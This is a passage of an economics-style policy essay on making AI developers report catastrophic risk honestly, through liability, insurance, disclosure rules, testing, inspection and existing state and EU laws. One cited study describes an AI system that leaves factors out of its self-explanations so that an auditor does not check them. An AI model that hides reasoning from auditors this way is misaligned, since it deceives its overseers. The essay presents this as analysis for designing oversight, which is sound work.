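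The developer can also change the ratio. A patch that halved the safer model's visible incidents without making a disaster less likely would save its developer 100. The regulator would be rewarding a cosmetic improvement, and it would underestimate the risk of disaster from then on. Minor incidents are also easier to conceal than disasters.

Combining the two kinds of charge helps somewhat. Suppose a developer pays $20 million per incident plus $10 billion after a disaster, the most it can afford. The average charges for the first two models stay the same. For the third, full release now costs 260 and restricted release 26, so the developer's preference for full release falls from 70 to 16. The developer still makes the wrong choice, but a slightly higher charge per incident would now change that choice without changing the safer developer's choice.

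### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A regulator can address the risk of non-payment by requiring the money in advance. A developer might have to deposit a bond of $27.8 billion, which it would lose after a disaster. But if borrowing the money cost even 2% a year more than the deposit earned, the bond would cost $556 million a year, more than the $400 million that full release is worth in total. Bonds therefore suit activities whose worst outcome is modest compared with the profits.

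The alternative is to admit only companies that already have enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule keeps out the companies with the weakest reasons to be careful, but also some whose benefit to society would exceed the harm they cause, so the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Applied to AI, the rule would favour large companies over start-ups with equally safe models.

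Insurance needs less money up front, because a premium reflects the average loss. But companies that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's earlier example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the injurer with $30,000 would never have to bear. So the government has to make the insurance compulsory.

Suppose the developer in the running example can pay $10 billion and must insure the other $40 billion. If the insurer can measure the risk, full release of the riskier model costs the developer 400 in premiums and 100 in expected payments of its own. The total is 500, the same as under strict liability, so the developer chooses restricted release. For the safer model the total is 200, so its developer chooses full release.

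An insurer that can't measure the risk has the same problem the regulator had originally. If half of all models are safer and half are riskier, it breaks even by charging 280 for full release and 28 for restricted release, and both developers then choose restricted release. It could do better by cutting the difference between the two premiums from 252 to 190. The developer of the safer model would pay up to 214 more for full release and the developer of the riskier one only up to 160, because each still has $10 billion of its own at stake. Like the earlier sorting by developers' own losses, this sorting fails once the value of release is uncertain.

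Insurance may also make developers less careful. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe precautions and adjust the premium. When they can't, it usually weakens the incentive, and a minimum asset requirement may work better. Insurers could check whether a developer limits access to its model much more easily than they could judge the quality of its safety research.

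### How much insurers would cover

Trout's 2025 article puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. Existing policies cover far less than that for AI. They have low limits on each claim and exclude radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the insured sum, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

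Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also said in the filing that no single insurer may be able to provide enough cover, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the United States will need government intervention to have a robust market for AI insurance.

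Trout proposes that the government require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. The government would also bar them from using *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their own parent company. Trout hopes the developers would then form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards and have companies review each other's incidents.

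Insurance cover of $2 billion is only 4% of the loss in the running example, so it would add little to the penalty. The case for it rests on what the insurer would do before a disaster. Members of a mutual insurer understand the technology and pay for each other's accidents, so they have the knowledge and the motive to spot a reckless member. American nuclear operators set up a mutual of this kind after Three Mile Island. It insures only members of an industry body that inspects plants, and the inspections influence premiums. But the operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before Three Mile Island, and that insurance didn't prevent the accident.

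Sharing the cost among rivals can also weaken the incentive. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to help pay for a major accident at any plant. Suppose five AI developers had a similar arrangement, in which the one at fault paid the first $10 billion and all five split the other $40 billion equally. The developer at fault would pay $18 billion of the $50 billion. Victims would receive full compensation, but the developer of the riskier model would still choose full release.

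Insurance against AI harm is also hard to price. In Trout's case studies, insurers handled recognised dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well, but they were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the US government to make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Insurers could then produce estimates before there are any losses to learn from, but they would still depend on developers for much of the information.

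### Could the largest developers pay?

Trout then asked which developers a liability of $20 billion would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have paid. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have, because they would have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster. Trout concluded that inability to pay was less of a problem than expected and was not the industry's main distortion.

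The leading start-ups have grown much larger since then. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed it among three American companies that might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each.

Trout's conclusion is compatible with the worry about catastrophic losses because the $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of the damage. A trillion-dollar company could probably pay the $27.8 billion needed in the running example, and perhaps the full $50 billion, but it couldn't pay for a pandemic that cost $5 trillion. Whether a developer is judgment-proof therefore depends on how much the disaster costs, and every developer is judgment-proof for the worst disasters.

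A highly valued company also has more to lose from a disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion expected a disaster to reduce its value by 3%, or $30 billion, that loss would be enough for the developer of the riskier model to choose restricted release without any penalty. But much of the company's value could disappear before victims collected any compensation, and a company that expected the government to rescue it would have less to fear.

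Trout thinks that competition distorts developers' choices more than a shortage of assets does. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. Under the penalty formula, if full release were worth 1,000 more than restricted release because it took customers from rivals, the penalty would have to exceed $111 billion. It would be better to charge the developer for its rivals' losses as well, as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism does.

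### Government indemnity priced by risk

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers cannot cover, and charge them in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The developer of the riskier model would then need 500 for full release, rather than 50,000. The fee could also cover the risk of extinction, since the government would collect it before any disaster happened.

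A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and surveyed experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honest answers without waiting for a disaster, Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method pays a reward for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. For example, if the experts predicted that 20% of them would put a risk above 1%, and 30% did, that answer earns a reward. Honesty is then each expert's best choice as long as most of the others are honest, which is a weaker standard than truthfulness.

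Developers would also want to keep their fees down. Trout suggests either offering much larger rewards or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The second option removes the developer's reason to understate its risk, but competitors would still gain by exaggerating it. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. That protects the survey from manipulation but dilutes the information that only developers have.

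The fee may be too crude. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so rewarded no other form of care. Yet the recommended fee for AI depends on computing power. Two models trained with the same computing power would incur the same fee, even if one were far more dangerous. Because the government would bear the loss, a developer that made its model safer after paying would gain nothing until a later survey lowered the fee for its next model.

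## Add tests, evidence and inspection where penalties fall short

A truthful report reveals what a developer believes, which may be wrong. Deterring a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger takes a higher penalty, which the regulator can set only if it knows how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can instead collect evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

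Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a developer and a regulator who are both unsure how much harm an AI model will do. They start from different beliefs, and neither is hiding anything. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the model to everyone or to a limited number of trial users. A trial may produce public evidence about the harm. In the second period, the developer can release the model widely or withdraw it.

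In the running example, suppose nobody yet knows whether the model is of the safer or the riskier kind. The regulator thinks the odds are even, so it prefers restricted release. The developer is 90% sure that the model is safer. Under strict liability, it expects to keep $170 million from full release and $127 million from restricted release, so it chooses full release. If it had shared the regulator's beliefs, it would have chosen restricted release. Guerreiro and colleagues prove more generally that a tax equal to the realised harm leads to the best decisions when beliefs agree, but fails when the developer is more optimistic than society.

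The regulator could instead charge in advance for the average harm, as in the earlier scheme (350 for full release and 35 for restricted release). The developer would then choose restricted release whatever it believed about harm to the public. But if a disaster would also cost the developer 10,000, its optimism would again affect its choice. The regulator puts the chance of disaster under full release at 0.7% and the developer puts it at 0.46%, so the regulator has to charge the developer an extra 24 to cover the difference in their estimates of the developer's own expected loss. The developer could avoid this extra charge by claiming to share the regulator's view, which gives it a reason to feign pessimism.

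An optimistic developer also expects a trial to produce good results and lead to approval, so it overestimates the trial's value and wants to enroll too many people. A tax to correct this would again depend on beliefs the regulator can't observe.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the size of the trial and making wider release conditional on the results. Suppose a trial with a million users would reveal the danger for certain, and a smaller trial would reveal it with a probability equal to the square root of its share of a million. (With 10,000 users, the probability is 10%.) The information is worth $100 million to society, and each trial user costs society a net $100. The best trial has 250,000 users, which gives a 50% chance of revealing the danger and costs $25 million. A developer that thought each user cost society only $50 would prefer a million users even if it had to pay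 that cost itself. With a limit of 250,000, every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator runs a trial of exactly that size, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

The taxes that fail in this comparison charge a fixed amount per user. The paper's appendix describes a tax that does as well as the limit, but it confiscates the developer's revenue unless the developer chooses exactly the right number of users, so it is in effect a limit.

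### What staged release assumes

The result depends on release being reversible, so that a model does no further harm once the developer withdraws it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case. The regulator then gains nothing from a trial, and its best option is to allow or forbid release based on its initial beliefs.

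The trial must also be informative. If the regulator in the running example starts with a 50% probability that the model is safer, a restricted release without a disaster raises it only to about 50.02%. The trial therefore has to measure something more common than disasters, such as how often users get past the safeguards.

A limit on the number of users works only if developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, because a more pessimistic developer would run a smaller trial than the regulator wants. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much users gain from the AI system. It measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so if those beliefs are wrong, staged release will put the regulator's mistake into practice.

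Guerreiro and colleagues say that their trial is not a way of making developers reveal hidden information. They favour taxes on realised harm when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides disagree little, and the regulator can enforce the taxes. In an extension with limited liability, where the tax can't exceed the developer's revenue, these taxes fail even when the two sides' beliefs agree, but testing followed by approval still works.

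Developers sometimes hold such trials voluntarily. The paper's example is Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model that began in April 2026.

### Silence as evidence

A developer often runs its own tests and decides which results to show. If an outsider can check those results, the developer of a riskier model can still say that its model is safer, but it can't produce a safer model's test results. The regulator can therefore treat two developers with the same valuation differently, even without payments, which it couldn't do if it could only ask questions.

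The regulator may not even have to demand the evidence. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about the number, but may say as little as it likes. If it labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If it leaves the box unlabelled, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

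Economists call this *unravelling*, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) credits the argument to a 1981 paper by Milgrom. Suppose five developers have models with risks of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1%, and each can prove its risk. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 0.6%, so the developers at 0.2% and 0.4% gain by disclosing. The average among the silent is then 0.8%, so the developer at 0.6% discloses. That raises the average to 0.9%, so the developer at 0.8% discloses too, and the regulator can infer that the one still silent has a risk of 1%. The process can't stop earlier, because the safest member of any silent group is safer than the group's average.

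Grossman also considers quality that nobody can verify directly. A seller can then offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers treat anything less than full cover as a sign of poor quality. Strict liability gives the public similar cover, except that the law imposes it.

People may be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin in which people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. A regulator can do better than an ordinary buyer by announcing in advance that it will treat a missing result as the worst possible one.

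### When silence can mean that nobody tested

That announcement is harsh on developers that have no results to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave the classic explanation of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' earnings. In the model as Smith presents it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, managers might not have the information, and those without it can't prove that they lack it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass as uninformed.

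Suppose 80% of models are of the safer kind, and some developers have run a perfect test on theirs. They disclose good results and withhold bad ones. The regulator doesn't charge for release and allows full release if the average risk is below about 0.56%.

| Share of developers that have tested | Average risk of the silent developers | What silence gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54% | Full release |
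| 50% | 0.60% | Restricted release |
| 80% | 0.73% | Restricted release |
| 100% | 1% | Restricted release |

In the top row, a developer that has found its model to be riskier keeps quiet and gets full release, worth 400 instead of 150. This works as long as fewer than about 29% of developers have tested their models. When more have tested, the regulator grants only restricted release to developers that keep quiet, so safer untested models are restricted too.

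AI companies may be similarly selective about stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The paper adds that publishing the details of a safeguard could show attackers how to get around it.

### When a warning helps a rival

A developer may also stay silent because of what its competitors would learn. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that can prove its model has a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made a technical advance, which may lead a rival to speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has the most to lose, so it withholds warnings more often.

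The following numbers are invented, but the results come from Ding's formulas. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a serious hazard are advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it faces an advanced one. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 30 and a less advanced one loses 10. A warning is worth 14 to the laboratory that gives it, and the cost of preparing one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

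| | Reward of 14 | Reward of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 16% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 12% | 24% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 20% | 40% |
| Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |

Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so races triggered by warnings become four times as common. A regulator that looked only at who was reporting would notice no change, because half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories.

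A confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce how often rivals react to each public warning. Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward is protection from an accident that would hurt it too, because the laboratory wouldn't give a warning that did more harm than good. If the reward includes a subsidy, warnings are no longer guaranteed to lower the risk.

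The Project Glasswing announcement reached both audiences, the public and rival developers. It told the public that Claude Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". It also included benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer progress from the warning alone. Ding says it can't be determined from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

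### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If developers withhold bad results, the regulator can make disclosure compulsory. But *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller can avoid breaching such a duty either by disclosing what it knows or by not finding out.

A developer may prefer not to know what kind of model it has, depending on how the regulator treats untested models and who pays for the harm. Suppose a free test would reveal the model's kind with certainty. The table shows what the test is worth on average, before anyone knows the result.

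| Value of a free, perfect test | Half of models are safer | 80% of models are safer |
|---|---|---|
| To society | 35 | 40 |
| To a developer that pays for all harm | 35 | 40 |
| To a developer that pays nothing and must disclose | 125 | −50 |
| To a developer that pays nothing and may stay silent | 125 | 0 |

When half of models are safer, an untested model gets restricted release. A test gives the model's developer an even chance of an upgrade worth 250, so the developer will test even if it must disclose the result. It would pay up to 125 for a test worth only 35 to society.

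When 80% of models are safer, an untested model gets full release. A developer that pays nothing for harm can then only lose from a test, with a 20% chance of losing 250, so it avoids the test even though testing is free and would benefit society. If the developer could keep bad results secret, it would have nothing to lose by testing, but the regulator would learn nothing from its silence. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a similar paradox, in which a seller tests and discloses the results unless the law requires disclosure.

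A regulator can therefore encourage testing by treating untested models more strictly, though this restricts some safe ones. It can also make developers pay for harm, which makes testing as valuable to them as it is to society.

Charges based on the evidence can do this without waiting for a disaster. Suppose half of models are safer, half of developers have tested, and the regulator charges each developer for the harm it expects given what the developer has shown. If disclosure is compulsory, the test is again worth 35 to a developer. If disclosure is voluntary, silent developers include some with bad results, so the charge for full release without evidence rises from 350 to 400. The test is then worth 45, because a developer who shows that its model is safer avoids the higher charge, while one with a bad result can stay silent. This excess is an example of a result in Shavell (1994), *Acquisition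 and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, in which voluntary disclosure gives too much incentive to acquire information and requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, are less favourable to compulsory disclosure. In their model, customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, but a firm usually captures only part of the benefit of better information. With a straight-line demand curve and compulsory disclosure, it captures exactly half, so it tests too little. Letting firms hide bad results makes testing more valuable to them, and the extra good results they disclose can outweigh the bad ones they withhold. Polinsky and Shavell find no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

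Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell find the two disclosure rules equivalent, since customers know they will be compensated. The second row of the table suggests a similar conclusion for harm to third parties. A developer that must pay for all harm will test out of self-interest. Disclosure rules affect testing most where the developer can't pay or won't have to.

Shavell's case for compulsory disclosure is also weaker if owners know something before they investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that compulsory disclosure then no longer gives the best result, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers are probably in this position, because they watch a model throughout training and may already suspect what a formal test would find.

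### What a duty to test changes

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. A duty to test means firms can no longer choose to stay ignorant. In the right-hand column of the table, society would gain 40 for each model, minus the cost of the test.

The regulator then has to specify the test. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test flame resistance for 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer required to run a particular set of tests could likewise remain ignorant of every danger those tests don't cover.

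Letting developers choose the test is also risky. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose what information to generate, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A planner can get more information and spend less on testing by raising the standard for a pass.

Test results also depend on chance. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model that fails on one sample of test cases may pass on another. Suppose a model passes if it gives no dangerous answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts. A model that answers 1% of prompts dangerously will pass 37% of the time. If its developer can run the test five times with new prompts and submit the best result, the model will pass 90% of the time. The duty to disclose therefore has to cover every test the developer runs, and the regulator could enforce this by making developers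 register each test beforehand.

### When the regulator can measure safety itself

A regulator that can test every model still needs a way to get developers to do more than the minimum. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, show that under a simple safety threshold, each developer spends just enough to reach it. They propose an *all-pay auction*, in which every participant pays its bid whether or not it wins. Each developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model safer. The regulator rejects models below the threshold, pairs the others at random and gives a reward, such as a tax credit, to the developer of the safer model in each pair.

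If both developers in a pair stopped at the threshold, either could win the whole reward by spending slightly more. The reward also attracts some developers who wouldn't recover the cost of reaching the threshold from release alone. In the paper's experiments, the auction raised safety by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a threshold alone.

But Bornstein and colleagues' auction assumes that the regulator can measure a submitted model's safety using its own data, drawn from the same distribution as the developer's. It also assumes that more spending always produces a safer model. The auction therefore rewards effort but doesn't get developers to disclose hidden risks. Like the charges for minor incidents, it can favour a model that tests well but is more likely to cause a disaster.

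### Inspecting some of the claims

When testing every model would cost too much, the regulator can inspect a few. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied lenders who must pay to find out how much a borrower has earned, a problem known as *costly state verification*. In his basic model, the lender inspects only when the borrower says it can't repay in full. A borrower has no reason to overstate its earnings, so the lender doesn't need to check one that says it can repay. In the running example, no developer gains by exaggerating the danger, so the regulator needs to inspect only those that claim their model is safer.

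Inspecting the developers that admit to the most danger would discourage truthful disclosure. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a similar problem in AI systems that explain their own decisions. In the paper's model, an auditor concentrates on the factors that the AI says were important. Under some conditions, the AI then does best to leave a factor out, because mentioning it would increase the chance of a check.

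To see how often the regulator must inspect, let *G* be the gain from an undetected lie, *F* the fine and *a* the probability of inspection. An inspector visits before release and always discovers the truth. A liar that escapes inspection gains *G*. A liar that doesn't gets the restricted release that it would have got anyway, and pays *F*. Lying doesn't pay if

(1 − *a*)*G* ≤ *aF*, or equivalently *a* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*).

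In the running example, *G* is 250. If an inspection costs 20, the requirements are as follows:

| Fine | Probability of inspection needed | Average inspection cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 250 | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 4 |
| 2,250 | 10% | 2 |
| 24,750 | 1% | 0.2 |

Without inspections, only a penalty above about $27.8 billion after a disaster would have stopped this developer from choosing full release. If the regulator inspects one claim in ten, a fine of $2.25 billion is enough, and many more companies could pay that. The regulator also collects the fine before any disaster happens, so inspection can work even for disasters that would leave nobody to sue.

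The regulator doesn't need to know the exact gain from lying. If *G* might be as high as 500, it can keep the fine at 2,250 and inspect 18% of claims. If the gain is smaller, the regulator has wasted some money on inspections but hasn't changed any honest developer's decision. Setting a penalty for harm too high, by contrast, would discourage releases worth allowing.

Inspectors' mistakes affect honest developers. If inspectors detect only 80% of lies, the regulator has to inspect 12.5% of claims instead of 10%. If they also wrongly fail 5% of the safer models they inspect, an honest developer has a 0.625% chance of losing 2,500 (the fine plus the value of the upgrade), or about 16 on average. Raising the fine and inspecting less often doesn't reduce this average loss.

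Inspectors should check the facts behind a report, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described and got the results it submitted. Fining a developer for a wrong estimate would punish honest disagreement. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) adds that a company can defeat even a penalty based on a scoring rule if it controls how outcomes are judged, so someone independent has to judge them.

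Inspectors need access as well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, and considers how much of their findings to publish. If everything is kept secret, companies may be more willing to host evaluators, but the public learns nothing about the reviews. Publishing standard ratings would help readers compare companies. One compromise is to announce a review's purpose and dates but not its findings.

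If the threat of inspection works, inspectors find only honest developers. Inspections then look pointless, and a regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to stop them. Developers that expect this will start to lie. The law can help by requiring the regulator to inspect a fixed share of claims, chosen at random.

How a fine is calculated influences who still cheats. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) describes a model in which firms below a certain quality must disclose it, and pay a penalty proportional to their misconduct if the authorities catch them hiding it. The worst firms comply, but firms just below the disclosure threshold illegally stay silent because the penalty is too weak to deter them. An AI regulator with a similar rule should expect concealment from developers whose models fall just below its threshold. A minimum fine for any concealment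 would make it less attractive.

### Lower fines for developers that come forward

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that reduced penalties for self-reporting can make enforcement cheaper without weakening deterrence. A similar discount encouraged reporting in the earlier example of hidden disasters, but the method also works for breaches that haven't yet caused harm.

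Suppose a developer can save 20 by skipping a compulsory test. Inspectors visit 10% of developers and impose a fine of 225 on any that skipped it, so a developer that skips the test pays 22.5 on average and loses money overall. Some developers will still miss the test, through carelessness or because they would save more than 22.5. The regulator offers to reduce the fine to 22 for any developer that admits the breach before an inspection. A developer that has missed the test now pays slightly less on average if it admits it. A developer deciding whether to skip the test would still pay 22 to save 20.

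If 30 of 100 developers come forward, the regulator needs to inspect only 10% of the other 70, which means seven inspections instead of ten. Inspections alone would have found about three of the 30 missed tests. The regulator now learns about all 30 and can order them before the models do any damage.

The discount has to stay small, because if the reduced fine were 15, a developer could skip the test, admit it at once and come out 5 ahead. A regulator could offer a larger discount if it also required the developer to run the missed test, which would take away the saving.

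## Judge existing AI disclosure rules by these conditions

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws on what AI developers must disclose about the dangers of their models. The laws differ in what developers report, whether a report affects what they may release, what they pay for a false report or for harm, and who can check the reports. None of the laws bases a payment on a developer's estimate of the risk. Only the European Union's law gives a regulator general power to keep a model off the market.

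### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, the thresholds they use and how they review safety before a release. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

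The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require developers to state how likely such an incident is. In the running example, both models could cause a $50 billion disaster, and either developer could truthfully write that it had found a material risk and taken steps to reduce it. The two reports might be identical, although the regulator would want full release for one model and restricted release for the other.

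A developer doesn't need approval to release a model, and it may publish the summary at the same time as the model, so the state may have no time to react. The only constraint on release is that the developer must by law follow its own framework. If the company has committed in its framework to holding back any model that crosses some threshold, releasing such a model is a violation. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wants to avoid violations therefore has a reason to make few commitments and word them vaguely.

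### Lies that can be proved

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that violates this ban can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same limit applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The law imposes no charge for harm, so anyone hurt by a model would have to rely on other laws.

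Suppose a developer's tests are consistent with any chance of disaster between 0.4% and 1%. Its safety researchers think 1% is right, but the company publishes 0.4%. A court might well find that figure reasonable, and the case would then depend on whether the company believed it. The attorney general could use a memo giving 1% as the company's best estimate as evidence that it didn't, but if nobody wrote the estimate down, the company would probably avoid liability.

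So a company faces a penalty only if someone can prove that what it published contradicted what it knew. A proper scoring rule doesn't require such proof. The good-faith exception still makes sense in a law that relies on fines for false statements. Without it, a developer that honestly disagreed with the state about a hard question could be fined for being wrong.

A ban of this kind also gives companies a reason to keep frank estimates out of their files. SB 53 counters this a little by requiring developers to keep the full text of a published document for five years if they remove trade secrets or other sensitive information from it. But the summaries for the Office of Emergency Services cover only the assessments a company has made, and how much it must assess depends largely on what it promised in its framework.

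### What the bill lost

Some of these weaknesses date from the last weeks before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments that the bill's supporters accepted to meet objections. Several of them bear directly on honest reporting:

| Subject | Earlier version | Law as passed | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Optional | False statements are harder to detect |
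| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | False statements cost less |
| False statements | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith | Honest mistakes are safe, and so are some lies |
| Some kinds of incident | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if they cause harm | The state gets fewer early warnings |
| Risk from internal use | Assessments made public | Confidential summaries | Outsiders can't check, but rivals learn less |
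| Contractors | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected | Fewer people can safely contradict the company |

Confidentiality is the only change that may have helped, since a public warning can prompt a rival to speed up. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that restricted who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report a violation.

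### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI, up to June 2026. All nine have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks and take steps to reduce them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. CSIS lists it as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protections. An early version required outside evaluation, but the legislature dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. When Hochul's office announced the signing, it put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

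Illinois kept the requirement for third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, its SB 315 obliges developers to have third parties evaluate their models, while California and New York only make developers disclose whether they did so. Illinois therefore no longer depends only on a developer's account of its own model, but the evaluator's account is less reliable if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes California lawmakers who want compulsory audits and are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls.

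The European Union's AI Act reaches further than any of the state laws. CSIS finds that it covers more models, because its computing-power threshold is lower and officials can also designate smaller models as risky. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. It doesn't require outside evaluation, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026). Article 101 of the Act allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

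A European report can therefore cause a developer to lose part of its market, which no report under the state laws can do directly. This makes the report more useful to the regulator, but it also gives the developer more to lose by being frank.

### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements. According to CSIS, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 led the White House to consider requiring a review before release. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. That month the government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from accessing Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic had been open about what Mythos could do, and other developers may have concluded that a company can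 lose customers by publicly describing a dangerous capability.

In September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check the controls against.

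KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Two weeks before the accord, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, had argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but that real security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

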